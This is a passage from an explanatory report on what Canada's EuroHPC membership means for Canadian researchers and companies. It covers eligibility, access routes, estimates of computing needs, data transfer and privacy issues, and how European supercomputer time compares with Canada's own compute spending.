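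EuroHPC has probably never had to apply that addition. Ten of its other eleven non-EU members were associated with Horizon 2020, and the eleventh, the United Kingdom, kept its Horizon 2020 rights under its withdrawal agreement with the EU. Canada is the first member whose users qualify for the older machines through membership alone. The list of eligible countries in the same guidance was written before Canada joined and does not include it.

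The Board could remove the doubt by making an exception for Canada under paragraph 5. It may already have done so in a decision that EuroHPC has not posted. Until EuroHPC updates its guidance, the safest source is each call's terms of reference, which list any restrictions.

Membership may also be a useful fallback. Paragraph 4 names Horizon Europe but makes no provision for the programme that will replace it in 2028. If Canada's talks on the new programme run late, its researchers may have to rely on Canada's status as a participating state. Canada would then be better off if EuroHPC followed its own guidance rather than only the regulation's text.

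### The Union's share

Even where Canadians qualify, they can apply to EuroHPC only for the EU's share of a machine's computing time. This share is proportional to what the EU pays towards buying and running the machine, up to 50% for the largest machines, such as JUPITER, and 35% for mid-range ones. If a mid-range machine costs €100 million over its lifetime and the EU pays €30 million, EuroHPC allocates 30% of the computing time, and users in all eligible countries compete for it.

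The rest of a machine's time belongs to the host country, or to the group of countries backing the machine, because they pay the remaining costs. Germany controls at least half of JUPITER's time. The other half of Alice Recoque's time will go to France, the Netherlands and Greece. Canada's membership gives it no claim on this time. A Canadian could work with a German team that has won some of Germany's allocation, if the German rules allow it, but this was also possible before Canada joined.

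EuroHPC can sell at most 20% of the EU's share of a machine's time for commercial use. If the EU paid for half the machine, that is at most a tenth of the total time. The EU can require direct access for emergencies or for its own security and defence. The Board monitors how much time users from each participating state receive, and can change how it divides time between types of user or activity if the balance looks wrong.

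The Union's share of computing time can grow, because the rules of January 2026 let Member States give EuroHPC some of their own time on a machine. EuroHPC must use that time mainly for start-ups and smaller companies. Member States can also offer time on national supercomputers that EuroHPC did not buy. If a Member State's machine is fast enough, the state can obtain a "EuroHPC AI and Compute Infrastructure Seal" for it, and EuroHPC must then connect the machine to the network.

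Canada cannot obtain this seal for the public supercomputer it plans to build, because only Member States may request one. It might still be able to connect the machine to the European network, since the 2021 regulation allows EuroHPC to link computing resources that participating states offer voluntarily. Under the regulation's preamble, international access should be based mainly on reciprocity. Solomon told BetaKit that once the machine is built, Canada would be open to including it in the network.

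### Quantum computers

EuroHPC quantum computers legally count as EuroHPC supercomputers, so Article 16 applies to them in the same way. Canadians should therefore have access to any that EuroHPC acquired after 2020. The Union's share is again up to 50%, and the machines must be in the EU.

Fewer of them may be available than the official count implies. McLauchlan put the number at ten when Canada joined, but EuroHPC JU's *Press Releases* describes SOL, which opened in Bologna in 2026, as the sixth. Some of the ten may still be on order or being installed. The Board can also set special conditions for particular types of user or application, and it might do so for quantum computing, given the EU's concern about military uses.

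### AI factories

The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2024) created the legal category of AI factory. It also introduced "AI-optimised" supercomputers, which are mainly for training large general-purpose models and in which the Union's share can be up to 50%. The Board must reserve some access for start-ups and smaller companies. Only projects to develop "trustworthy and ethical" AI in line with the EU's values are eligible.

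Canadians qualify for new AI-optimised machines through Horizon Europe, since EuroHPC could not buy machines in this category before 2024. But an existing computing centre can also become an AI factory if its supercomputer is powerful enough. An AI factory may therefore run on a machine from before 2021, so a Canadian applicant has to check which machine it uses.

EuroHPC's guidance on AI factories almost certainly gives an incomplete description of who can apply to the call for AI in science. It describes the call as open to applicants from Member States and countries associated with Horizon 2020, which would exclude Canadians. But EuroHPC was already offering Arrhenius through that call in June 2026, and Arrhenius is a new machine that paragraph 4 gives Canadians a right to use. Companies apply through a separate call for industrial innovation, which has its own eligibility criteria.

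### AI gigafactories

The EU expects each planned AI gigafactory to need at least three to four times as many advanced AI chips as the EU's most powerful AI factories. Based on JUPITER, that would be roughly 70,000 to 100,000 chips. In July 2026 the European Commission offered €10 billion towards seven of the gigafactories, according to the Associated Press article *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026).

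The public share of a gigafactory would be smaller than that of a supercomputer. Under the rules that the Council of the European Union adopted in January 2026, the EU pays up to 17% of the capital cost of the computing equipment and participating states must at least match it. Each receives computing time in proportion to its payment. If both paid exactly 17%, the time would divide as follows:

| Part of the gigafactory's time | Who controls it | How Canadians could use it |
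|---|---|---|
| 17% | EuroHPC | By applying, because Canada is associated with Horizon Europe |
| 17% | The states that helped to pay | No right of access, unless Canada helps to pay |
| 66% | The private consortium | As customers, on terms set for users outside the EU |

EuroHPC's part would be free for public bodies and for smaller companies' own innovation work. Customers of the private consortium would face closer scrutiny. Each gigafactory's contract must set eligibility conditions for users from outside the EU, in line with the security rules for investors. If an access agreement with a non-EU organisation might affect the EU's security or autonomy, the public body overseeing the gigafactory must approve it in advance.

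A non-EU country can sign an "AI gigafactory Cooperation Agreement" with EuroHPC. The agreement specifies whether companies controlled by the country's citizens or firms may invest in a gigafactory and use it. In principle, companies based in a country that has signed are exempt from the usual restrictions on investors from outside EuroHPC.

Canada has less need of such a cooperation agreement than a country outside EuroHPC, because companies based in participating states may already join a bidding consortium. An agreement could still be useful because it concerns who controls a company rather than where it is based, so it could cover a Canadian-owned company in a third country. It could also set clearer terms for Canadian customers who want to buy computing time. There is no known public report that Canada has signed or requested one.

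## How a Canadian team applies for computing time

EuroHPC allocates its share of computing time through eight routes. The smallest gives a company new to supercomputers a few thousand GPU-hours within days, and the largest gives a research team a year on some of Europe's fastest machines. A Canadian team applies directly to EuroHPC online and does not need a European partner.

### Checking eligibility

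A Canadian team is safest applying for time on machines that EuroHPC bought after 2020, such as JUPITER and Arrhenius, because the team's right to use older machines is less certain. EuroHPC also sets conditions for applicants.

*Calls for Access & Peer-Review* (Meštrović, 2023) lists two of the eligibility conditions. The principal investigator (the researcher who leads the project) and the other team members must all work for organisations in eligible countries. The principal investigator's contract must also run for more than three months after the allocation ends, presumably so that someone is still there to write the final report. If the allocation ends on 31 March 2028, the contract has to last beyond June. A postdoctoral researcher on a short contract should probably ask a permanent colleague to lead the application.

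The condition on team members might exclude a Canadian team's collaborators at American universities, because the United States is not associated with Horizon Europe. These conditions date from 2023 and may have changed. The current version is in the call's terms of reference.

The centre that runs a machine can add its own restrictions. *EuroHPC Projects*, a guide from CINECA, the Italian consortium that operates Leonardo, makes applicants responsible for checking that they are eligible for the system they request. A team that gets this wrong is likely to fail the eligibility check before any expert reviews its proposal.

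Companies must also check their size and ownership. ADR Association (2025), a European industry group for AI, data and robotics, says the AI factory routes for companies are open to applicants from countries associated with Horizon Europe, which include Canada. EuroHPC JU's *Playground Access to AI factories* refers to "European SMEs and startups", but this is probably loose wording rather than a legal test. A Canadian firm should still ask EuroHPC's helpdesk before preparing an application.

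Under the EU's usual definition, a small or medium-sized enterprise (SME) has fewer than 250 staff and either a turnover of at most €50 million or a balance sheet of at most €43 million. A company that belongs to a larger group generally has to count the group's staff and revenue too. A 30-person Toronto company owned by a large American corporation would therefore usually not qualify, because of the group's size rather than the owner's nationality.

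### Choosing a route

*How to access European supercomputers in 2026*, a guide from IT4Innovations, the Czech national supercomputing centre, gives the deadlines and decision times for the research routes. The AI allocation sizes in the table come from the centre's 2025 slides, *Access to the EuroHPC JU supercomputers*, and EuroHPC may have changed them since.

EuroHPC measures most research allocations in node-hours. A node is one of the computers that make up a supercomputer. On JUPITER, and on the parts of LUMI and Leonardo built for AI, each node has four graphics chips (GPUs), so one node-hour equals four GPU-hours.

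| Route | Best for | Typical allocation | Duration | Deadlines | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Testing how code performs on a machine | Small, set for each machine | Up to 3 months | First of each month | Within 3 weeks |
| Development | Writing and improving code or AI methods | Small, set for each machine | 12 months | First of each month | Within 3 weeks |
| AI for Science | Research that uses or builds AI models | 20,000 to 90,000 node-hours | 6 months | Six in 2026, the last on 11 December | Within 1 month |
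| Regular | Large projects in any field | Large, with a maximum for each machine | 12 months | 30 March and 4 September in 2026 | Within 4 months |
| Extreme Scale | Projects that need the largest machines | Very large, set for each machine | 12 months | 4 May and 19 October in 2026 | Within 6 months |
| Playground | Small companies new to supercomputers | 5,000 GPU-hours | 1 to 3 months | None | 2 working days |
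| Fast Lane | Small companies with some experience | 10,000 to 50,000 GPU-hours | 1 to 3 months | None | 4 working days |
| Large Scale | Companies training large models | 50,000 to 2.4 million GPU-hours | 3, 6 or 12 months | Two a month | About 2 weeks after the deadline |

*EuroHPC Access Calls Webinar* (2026), from MaX, a European centre for materials simulation, describes the calls as "highly competitive". Success rates for each route would be more useful to an applicant. They may be in the activity report for 2025, which EuroHPC JU posted on 23 November 2026.

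AI for Science is normally the best first choice for a university group working with AI, because applicants get a decision within a month. The call is open to public bodies and to all scientific users, with or without a research grant (EuroHPC JU, 2025). Companies may apply only if they are taking part in a research project funded by an EU programme. A Canadian firm in a Horizon Europe consortium would therefore qualify, but firms outside such projects have to use the company routes.

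Regular access suits large simulations, such as those of the climate or new materials. In its Regular call, EuroHPC JU (2025) offered LUMI, Leonardo, MareNostrum 5 and several smaller machines, but not JUPITER. A team that needs JUPITER for a year-long project has to use Extreme Scale access, which also includes LUMI, Leonardo and MareNostrum 5.

Canada joined EuroHPC eleven days after the last Extreme Scale deadline of 2026. If EuroHPC keeps the same calendar in 2027, a Canadian team that applies in early May would start work around the beginning of October, almost a year after the Montreal summit. The team could test its code on JUPITER much sooner through the benchmark route.

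A small company should choose among Playground, Fast Lane and Large Scale mainly by the size of its project. Playground is for trying out the technology. BSC AI Factory's *HPC Access*, from the supercomputing centre in Barcelona, recommends Fast Lane for applied research, pilot deployments and minimum viable products (first working versions). Large Scale is for mature projects that need more than 50,000 GPU-hours. Playground and Fast Lane users can request time on only one machine, so a company should choose that machine carefully.

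Applications close at 10 a.m. Central European time, which is normally 4 a.m. in Toronto and 1 a.m. in Vancouver, so a Canadian team should submit the day before. It should also check the deadline on EuroHPC's own site, because IT4Innovations listed one 2026 AI for Science deadline as 31 August, while EuroHPC JU listed it as 1 September.

Older guides can mislead applicants about which routes are available. *Access to the EuroHPC JU infrastructure*, a 2024 slide deck by Karasek, describes a route for "AI and Data-Intensive Applications" that is not on the 2026 list.

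### Testing the code

A program that runs well on ten chips may run badly on a thousand, because the chips have to exchange results and wait for one another, and some steps cannot be divided between them. If a fraction s of the work cannot be divided, Amdahl's law gives the greatest possible speed-up on N chips as 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N).

If 1% of a program's work cannot be divided among chips, the program runs about 50 times as fast on 100 chips as on one, and about 91 times as fast on 1,000. By moving from 100 chips to 1,000, the team would get less than double the speed and use about five and a half times as many GPU-hours for the same result. Communication delays between chips usually make the real figures worse.

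The team runs the same calculation on, say, 4, 8, 16 and 32 nodes and plots the speed. If the curve flattens, so that doubling the nodes no longer comes close to doubling the speed, the team should either improve the code or ask for fewer nodes at a time.

EuroHPC offers benchmark access for these tests and expects applicants to include the results in a later proposal for regular or extreme scale access (EuroHPC JU, 2025). It awards benchmark time in order of arrival until the month's quota runs out. If an applicant submits two proposals in the same month, the second goes behind those from other applicants, so a team that wants to try two machines should send the more important request first.

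A team whose code needs serious work should instead use the development route, which lasts a year. In its call for that route, EuroHPC JU (2025) listed JUPITER but said its Booster, the part with the graphics chips, was unavailable for the time being. A team that wants to develop code on the Booster should check whether this has changed.

A Canadian team can do some of the testing at home. Several of Canada's national research clusters have Nvidia H100 chips, which are closely related to the GH200 chips in JUPITER and Arrhenius. These tests can expose the worst problems before the team applies, but they cannot replace a benchmark on the European machine, because the network between the nodes is different.

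A team that requests benchmark time by 1 January should have it by about 22 January. For a regular access deadline in late March, that leaves about nine weeks to run the tests and write the proposal. If the team waits until 1 March, it will have only about a week.

### Estimating the need

An applicant has to say how much computing time the project needs and show how it arrived at the figure. For training a language model, a standard rule gives a reasonable first estimate:

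operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words or parts of words that developers train it on. The 6 is an approximation. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, then about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

Take a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text:

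6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations

The team then divides the number of operations by the speed of a chip. An Nvidia H100 or GH200 has a peak of nearly 10¹⁵ operations per second on the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training. No real program reaches that peak, because the chips spend part of their time moving data or waiting. An effective speed of 4 × 10¹⁴, about 40% of the peak, is good but achievable. At that speed, the training takes 1.8 billion chip-seconds, or 500,000 GPU-hours. On 1,000 chips, it would take about three weeks.

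The next table compares this with the largest allocation on each route for which there is a single limit.

| Route | Maximum in GPU-hours | Share of the training run it would cover |
|---|---|---|
| Playground | 5,000 | 1% |
| Fast Lane | 50,000 | 10% |
| AI for Science | 360,000 (90,000 node-hours) | 72% |
| Large Scale | 2,400,000 | All of it, almost five times over |

Benchmark and development allocations are far too small for a run like this. For regular and extreme scale access, the team would compare the 125,000 node-hours it needs with the call's maximum for each machine.

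A small company could therefore apply through Large Scale and have a decision in about two weeks. A university could train the same model through AI for Science only if it cut the training text to about 10.8 trillion tokens. Otherwise it would have to use regular or extreme scale access and wait months.

The estimate depends heavily on the effective speed. Leonardo's A100 chips are older, and their peak speed on 16-bit arithmetic is below 4 × 10¹⁴. At 40% of that peak, they would need roughly 1.5 million GPU-hours to train the same model. Even on newer chips, 500,000 GPU-hours may be too low. Meta reported using about 1.3 million GPU-hours on H100s to train Llama 3 8B, a model of the same size, on about the same amount of text. Its effective speed was about 1.5 × 10¹⁴.

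A team should therefore replace the assumed speed with one measured in its own benchmark. It also needs to add time for trial runs, restarts after failures and tests of the finished model. A team that asks for exactly 500,000 GPU-hours is likely to run out before it finishes.

### Writing the proposal and passing review

Regular and extreme scale access each have separate tracks for science, industry and public administration. The principal investigator's employer determines the track, so a hospital researcher and a company researcher with the same project might apply through different tracks. EuroHPC JU provides technical guidelines and a template for the project's scope and plan.

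A good scientist without much supercomputing experience is most likely to struggle with the technical part. The University of Stuttgart warns its own researchers that the proposal requires detailed knowledge of the program, including its algorithms and how well each runs in parallel. It also expects applicants to explain why a smaller machine would not be enough. For extreme scale access, it tells researchers to support the application with a benchmark report showing good results.

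A proposal without such a report may fail even if the science is excellent, because the reviewers have no evidence that the program can use the machine. A report from a different machine, or from far fewer nodes than the project needs, leaves them with much the same doubt.

Technical reviewers first check whether an extreme scale project can run on the chosen system, and scientific experts then assess its merit. EuroHPC JU ranks the proposals on three criteria: excellence, innovation and impact, and quality of implementation. For regular access, the Access Resource Committee, made up of scientists and engineers, ranks the proposals and recommends which should receive time. The Governing Board, where Canada now has a seat, approves the awards.

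AI for Science uses the same three criteria but does not rank proposals. EuroHPC JU awards time to acceptable proposals in the order they arrive, so an early proposal can succeed ahead of a better one submitted later. The Playground route has no scientific competition. A company briefly explains why its project is relevant, and EuroHPC checks only that it is eligible and technically feasible.

EuroHPC's routes for companies also include a fast track, but few Canadian firms can use it. According to ADR Association, certain winners of the European Innovation Council's Accelerator, an EU funding scheme for start-ups, get computing time without further evaluation and ahead of other applicants. Canada has not joined the part of Horizon Europe that includes the Accelerator.

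EuroHPC seems to keep roughly to its timetable. It posted the Board's decision on a regular access round on 27 July 2026, just under four months after the March deadline. It posted the latest extreme scale decision on 17 November, more than six months after the May deadline, although it published several decisions that day and may have told the applicants earlier.

EuroHPC is about to replace its application website. The Board has approved a supplier for the new peer-review platform, but EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Calls* tells applicants to keep using the existing one for now. EuroHPC may not transfer everything to the new platform, so it is safer for applicants to keep their own copies of drafts and past proposals.

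### Starting work and moving the data

Once a team is awarded computing time, it deals mostly with the centre that runs the machine. HPC Vega's *EuroHPC Access* describes the procedure at the Slovenian centre. The applicant fills in a data protection agreement and sends a public SSH key, one half of a pair of digital keys used to log in securely without a password. The centre's staff then register the key and open the account.

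A project that uses personal data, such as medical records, must comply with Canadian privacy laws as well as its agreement with the centre. These laws differ between provinces and between types of organisation. Quebec, for example, requires an organisation to assess the privacy risks before it sends personal information outside the province. A hospital or research ethics board may also have promised patients that their data would stay in Canada, which can rule out a European machine even where the law would allow it.

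European law applies as well, because a computing centre in the EU has to follow the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) even when the data is about Canadians. This can complicate sending the data back to Canada. The European Commission has recognised Canada's protection of personal data as adequate, but only for organisations covered by the federal privacy law for commercial activity, which generally does not cover university research. A university may therefore need a contract with the centre, using clauses the Commission has approved, before the centre can return the data.

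Teams often discover these problems only after EuroHPC has awarded the time, when a data custodian refuses permission. A team should get that permission before it applies. If it cannot get permission, it may be able to remove the identifying details, use artificial data for the large runs, or keep the sensitive part of the project on a Canadian machine.

Even data without legal restrictions has to cross the Atlantic. The 15 trillion tokens in the example take up about 60 terabytes at four bytes each. Moving them over a connection that sustains one gigabit per second would take five and a half days.

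An ordinary file transfer may be slower still, and a faster line will not necessarily help, because the sending computer transmits a limited amount of data and then waits for the receiving computer to confirm that it has arrived. Between Canada and central Europe, the round trip takes about a tenth of a second. If the computer can send 4 megabytes before it has to wait, it moves at most 40 megabytes per second, and the 60 terabytes take more than 17 days. That is nearly a fifth of a company's time under a three-month Fast Lane allocation.

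The sign of this problem is a transfer that runs far below the speed of the line while the chips sit idle. Tools that open many connections at once largely solve it. With 20 such connections, the same transfer would take less than a day if the networks at both ends can carry it. A team can also download public datasets directly to the European machine instead of sending its own copy. The planned transatlantic cable may help eventually, but it won't help a team applying now.

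The team also has to copy its results from the supercomputer. HPC Vega allows one month for this after a project ends, and other centres may set different limits. A team with large outputs should start copying them while the project is still running.

### Fees and obligations

Access through EuroHPC's calls is free, according to EuroHPC JU's *FAQs*. Users must acknowledge EuroHPC in their publications, contribute to events where it presents results, and submit a final report. The report is due within three months of the end of a regular or extreme scale project. A team that wants to continue with another extreme scale allocation must also report on the first one.

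The machines are for research and development with a civilian focus, so a Canadian team with a military sponsor should expect questions about its purpose, even if the research is basic.

Universities, and companies that use regular access, must normally publish the results of their free computing time openly. Small firms that use an AI factory for their own innovation work are the exception and can keep their results private. Otherwise, the free time would be much less attractive to start-ups, because they would have to show competitors what they had learned.

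Commercial users pay the market price. A start-up that trains a new model for its first product is doing innovation work, but running the finished product for paying customers on the same machine is commercial use. A pilot with a few customers falls in between, so a company should ask the AI factory which category applies before it starts.

According to ADR Association, paid commercial use is capped at 20% of the Union's share, and the free AI routes for companies have a separate limit of 30% of that share.

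### Help for applicants

The most useful support for a first application is probably EPICURE, a European project whose specialists give applicants and users free help with measuring a program's performance and making it run on more nodes. IT4Innovations also invites teams to contact its staff if they are unsure about the routes, but it does not specify whether this includes teams in Canada.

Five days after Canada joined, EuroHPC held an online session on the AI factory calls, including how it evaluates applications. The session's programme, given in EuroHPC JU's *User Forum Webinar* (2026), also included two European projects: MINERVA, which gives technical help with AI, and FF+, which presented funding for small companies. EuroHPC planned to record the session, so Canadian teams that missed it may be able to watch it.

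EuroHPC JU announced Canadians' access in general terms, so a team should get a written answer on whether it may use the machine it has chosen, especially an older one. In Canada, a good first contact is the Digital Research Alliance of Canada, which coordinates the national clusters used by most Canadian academics. Staff who support those clusters may already know how a team's program performs when it runs on many chips at once, which is much of what European reviewers will want to see.

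## How much computing Canada gains

Canadian teams could plausibly get between 2 million and 6 million GPU-hours a year on JUPITER, the largest European machine. That is equivalent to running 230 to 720 of its graphics chips day and night all year.

Canada has no known published quota of computing time. Neither EuroHPC JU nor the Prime Minister of Canada gave an amount when announcing the country's access. Canadian teams must compete with other applicants for time, so they could receive none in a bad year. Any estimate therefore depends on assumptions about how much time they will request and how often they will succeed.

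### An estimate for JUPITER

| Step | Calculation | GPU-hours a year | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole machine | 24,000 chips × 8,760 hours | 210 million | Every chip runs all year |
| Union's share | 50% of 210 million | 105 million | Time follows the EU's payment |
| Canada, by population | 6% of 105 million | 6.3 million | Each country gets time in proportion to its population |
| Canada, by applications | 12 proposals × 1/3 × 500,000 | 2 million | One proposal in three succeeds, and each winner gets 500,000 GPU-hours |

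The first two steps are fairly reliable. Maintenance and faults might reduce the total by a tenth. The Union's share follows from the funding. EuroHPC owns JUPITER outright and paid half its cost, according to EuroHPC JU (2025), while the German federal government and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia split the rest.

The 6% is Canada's share of the population of the 39 participating states, about 41 million out of roughly 685 million. Users in some other countries associated with Horizon Europe, such as South Korea and Ukraine, can also apply, so Canada's share of the eligible population is slightly smaller. Population is a weak guide, though, because EuroHPC awards time to proposals, not countries. Canada will probably win less than 6% at first, because few Canadian researchers have ever applied, but its unusually strong AI research community could eventually win more.

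The estimate by applications is more realistic for the early years, though its inputs are guesses. It assumes that each successful proposal receives 500,000 GPU-hours, which is what a team would need to train the 8-billion-parameter model in the earlier example. With six proposals and a success rate of 20%, Canada would get 600,000 GPU-hours. With 30 proposals and a success rate of 40%, it would get 6 million, close to its share by population. The number of good Canadian proposals therefore matters at least as much as the success rate, and it is the one Canada can influence.

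The total for 2027 will probably be lower than in later years, because a team that wins extreme scale access in the May round would use only about a quarter of its allocation by year's end.

### The other European machines

LUMI, Leonardo and MareNostrum 5 have about 30,000 graphics chips in total, but most are older and slower than JUPITER's. The three machines' combined peak speed on 16-bit arithmetic equals that of about 13,500 JUPITER chips. If EuroHPC controls half of their time and Canada again gets 6% of EuroHPC's share, that adds the equivalent of about 400 JUPITER chips, or 3.5 million GPU-hours a year.

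This smaller amount may be the only computing time Canada gains from membership, since Canadians could probably have applied for time on JUPITER before Canada joined. Researchers won't submit proposals if they don't know they are eligible, so the publicity from Montreal may matter more than the legal change.

The computing available to Canada should grow. Alice Recoque, the French exascale machine, will arrive in 2027, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). EuroHPC also plans 15 new AI-optimised supercomputers and one major upgrade, which it expects to increase Europe's AI computing capacity fivefold, according to the slides *High-Performance Computing* (2026). The largest AI factories would each have around 25,000 advanced processors, about as many as JUPITER. Canada's access would not necessarily grow fivefold, because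 the Union's share differs between machines and demand will also rise.

### What Canada has at home

Canada's public research clusters are small by international standards. According to Hemmadi, in *Canada needs a builder for one of the world's most powerful supercomputers*, no Canadian machine was among the world's 50 fastest as of November 2025. Fir, at Simon Fraser University in British Columbia, was 78th and has 640 Nvidia H100 chips. The four national clusters renewed in 2025 (Fir, Nibi, Rorqual and Trillium) have roughly 1,500 of these chips in total.

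An H100 is about as fast as the graphics processor in a JUPITER chip, so they can be compared directly. Canada's share of JUPITER would equal nearly half of those 1,500 chips if estimated by population, and about 15% if estimated by applications. Either would be a real gain for university researchers. JUPITER also lets one team use thousands of chips at once, which no Canadian cluster can offer. Many researchers already run large projects on systems outside the country, said Nancy Ross, vice-principal for research at Queen's University in Ontario, according to *Queen's, Simon Fraser University partner on bid for national supercomputing system* in The Queen's Journal.

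The federal government is spending far more on computing at home than the European time is worth. Its 2024 budget provided C$2 billion over five years, which ISED's *Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy* divides into C$700 million for commercial data centres, C$1 billion for public machines and C$300 million to help companies buy computing. (ISED is Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the federal industry department.) The government has since added money, so the current budget lines are larger:

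| Budget line | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| AI Compute Challenge | Up to C$700 million | Commercial AI data centres in Canada |
| AI Sovereign Compute Infrastructure Program | Up to about C$890 million | One large public supercomputer |
| Existing public clusters | Up to C$200 million | More capacity in the near term |
| AI Compute Access Fund | C$1 billion | Subsidies for smaller companies that buy computing time |

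The government also plans a smaller secure facility for research that includes national security work. The two middle lines exceed the C$1 billion that the original strategy set aside for public machines, because the 2025 budget added to the supercomputer's funding. BetaKit's *Canada opens applications to build a public AI supercomputer* put the whole strategy at C$2.4 billion, before the latest increase in the Access Fund.

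That increase added C$700 million, according to Telecompaper's *Canadian govt boosts investment in AI Compute Access Fund*. On 26 November 2026, Solomon announced that the fund would now pay 80% of a company's costs if the company buys from a "sovereign" provider, as Nichols (2026) reported in *Feds will now pay 80 percent of costs*. Health and life science companies have until 4 January 2027 to apply under the current call.

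The European time is small beside this fund. Canada's share of JUPITER by population is 6.3 million GPU-hours a year, worth about C$25 million at an assumed price of C$4 per GPU-hour. If the fund spent its whole C$1 billion at the 80% rate, companies could buy C$1.25 billion of computing. That is about 310 million GPU-hours, or roughly 50 years of Canada's share, and it would still be 25 years' worth at twice the price. But the fund is for companies, so university groups have much more reason than start-ups to care about EuroHPC.

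In its 2026 budget, published in early November, the government also promised to help Canadian AI companies get access to 500 megawatts of sovereign computing. Canada now has about 300 megawatts of AI data centre capacity, according to a Boston Consulting Group estimate cited in *Canadian tech sees promise in federal government's 500-MW sovereign AI compute pledge* (Scott, 2026). If JUPITER were divided by population, Canada's share would use about half a megawatt.

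The pledge addresses a financing problem. Data centre developers need large, reliable customers before banks will lend to them, so they prefer to sell to established foreign firms. The government apparently plans to pool smaller companies' demand and guarantee their purchases. Sean Mullin, a former adviser to the prime minister who helped design the C$2 billion strategy, told Scott that 500 megawatts was a lot now but might be a small share of demand by 2028 or 2029. Officials still seem to be working out the details, so start-ups cannot count on this capacity soon.

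### The planned public supercomputer

The public supercomputer should eventually give Canadian researchers much more computing than EuroHPC does. ISED is offering up to about C$890 million over seven fiscal years, starting in 2026–27, to design, build and operate it, according to its *Program guide*. The money will go to a single university or non-profit organisation, or to a consortium led by one. Queen's and Simon Fraser are bidding together.

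Applications closed on 1 June 2026. ISED had planned to notify the winner in the fall (*SCIP Call for Applications*, 2026), but Solomon told McLauchlan in Montreal that the announcement would come "early in the new year". The host must aim to provide significant service within 18 months of signing its funding agreement. If it signs in March 2027, researchers could start using the machine around September 2028, perhaps before installation is complete.

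According to ISED's *AI Sovereign Compute Infrastructure Program FAQ*, the machine must be large enough to matter nationally, but no specific size is required. The budget gives a rough idea of what is possible. At about C$1.60 to the euro, C$890 million is about €550 million, slightly more than the €500 million that EUbusiness gives as the EU and German investment in JUPITER. But chips have become more expensive, and the money also has to cover running costs.

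If the host spends C$600 million on equipment and each chip costs C$60,000 to C$100,000, including its share of the network, storage and cooling, it could buy 6,000 to 10,000 chips. If each is a little over twice as fast as one of JUPITER's, the machine would match 14,000 to 23,000 JUPITER chips. These prices are guesses, but even the lower result is about 20 times Canada's share of JUPITER by population. The host may also raise money from provinces or companies, since ISED asks applicants to show they can attract other funding.

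Applicants must plan to give industry a portion of this capacity, which may include paid access for companies that want to keep their work private. Even so, EuroHPC will probably be most valuable to Canadian researchers in the two years before the Canadian machine opens. After that, they will need JUPITER mostly for very large calculations or joint work with Europeans.

### Could the Canadian machine join the European network?

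Solomon is open to this. EuroHPC could not own a supercomputer in Canada, but Canada could volunteer some of the machine's time.

ISED requires that Canadian institutions decide "who can use the infrastructure and for what purposes" and that no foreign government or supplier be able to cut off access on its own. Canada therefore could not let EuroHPC freely allocate part of the machine, as a European host does with the Union's share.

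A more limited arrangement would probably satisfy both sides. Canada could reserve 5% of the machine, for example, for European projects, let EuroHPC's experts rank the proposals, and have a Canadian body make the final awards. On an 8,000-chip machine, European teams would get the equivalent of 400 chips. Data would be less of an obstacle than it may seem, because the host has to keep open research separate from sensitive data such as health records, and European users could be limited to the open part.

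The technical connection would involve a shared login, a common way to submit work, and a fast network for moving data. Canada might have to pay for its side of the connection because, under the preamble to the Council of the European Union's 2021 regulation, the money for connecting machines comes from the Digital Europe Programme and the Connecting Europe Facility, and Canada is associated with neither. The host must integrate the machine with Canada's existing account and allocation systems, so EuroHPC would probably connect to those.

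The regulation's principle of reciprocity gives Canada a good reason to offer the other members something. For now, Canada has little to offer except time on clusters that its own researchers need. If Canadians win a lot of time on European supercomputers before 2028, other members may reasonably ask what they will get in return.

Canada might also set up an AI factory antenna, a national support centre that links local users to an AI factory elsewhere. By March 2026, EuroHPC had selected 13 antennas, some outside the EU, according to *High-Performance Computing*. An antenna would not need a Canadian supercomputer, so Canada could have its antenna well before 2028 if EuroHPC opens another call.

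### The largest AI data centres

JUPITER is among the five fastest machines in the TOP500 ranking, but that ranking leaves out most of the data centres where companies train their largest AI models. In 2025, the American company xAI reported having about 200,000 Nvidia chips at Colossus, its first site in Memphis. That was more than eight times as many as JUPITER has, and American companies have since built larger sites. The United States is also far ahead in public research computing. Its planned Solstice machine will have 100,000 Nvidia chips, according to Hemmadi.

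The AI gigafactories would narrow the gap but not close it. *High-Performance Computing* describes each as having more than 100,000 advanced processors, using 100 to 250 megawatts and costing €4 billion to €5 billion. All seven planned gigafactories would together use 700 to 1,750 megawatts, which is about 0.6 to 1.5 times the 1,200 or so megawatts planned for OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas.

Power is only a rough measure of computing, because newer chips do more work per watt and some of the electricity goes to cooling, but the difference is too large for this to change the conclusion. Bell, the Canadian telecommunications company, plans a data centre in Saskatchewan with the same capacity as Abilene, nearly five times that of the largest gigafactory. This one commercial project may therefore give Canada more AI computing within its borders than it could use through EuroHPC, though Bell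 will decide who gets it.

Chinese centres are harder to compare because their operators publish less about them. The largest appear to be much smaller than the American ones, mainly because the best chips are scarce in China, but they are probably still larger than JUPITER.

Loupia (2026) writes in *Pour peser davantage dans l'IA face aux États-Unis, l'Europe ouvre ses supercalculateurs* that Europe gains a valuable ally in Canada, but that the two together still do not catch up with the giant American centres. This is correct, and Canada's EuroHPC membership does almost nothing to close the gap, because Canada brings no large machine and sharing European machines among more users does not make them faster.

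The comparison with American sites is fair for the gigafactories, because European officials promote them as essential for competing globally and for training the most complex models. The usual objection, that public machines have a different purpose, is a good defence of EuroHPC as a research programme. EuroHPC gives many research groups free time on JUPITER, and most of them need far less than a whole data centre.

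### What the European machines can and cannot do

The table uses the rule from the sizing example, with the same effective speed per chip, to compare each job with the 6.3 million GPU-hours that Canada would get if hours were allocated by population.

| Training job | GPU-hours needed | Compared with Canada's yearly share |
|---|---|---|
| Adapting a 70-billion-parameter model with 1 billion tokens | About 300 | Far below 1% |
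| Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens | 500,000 | 8% |
| Training a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens | 4.4 million | 70% |
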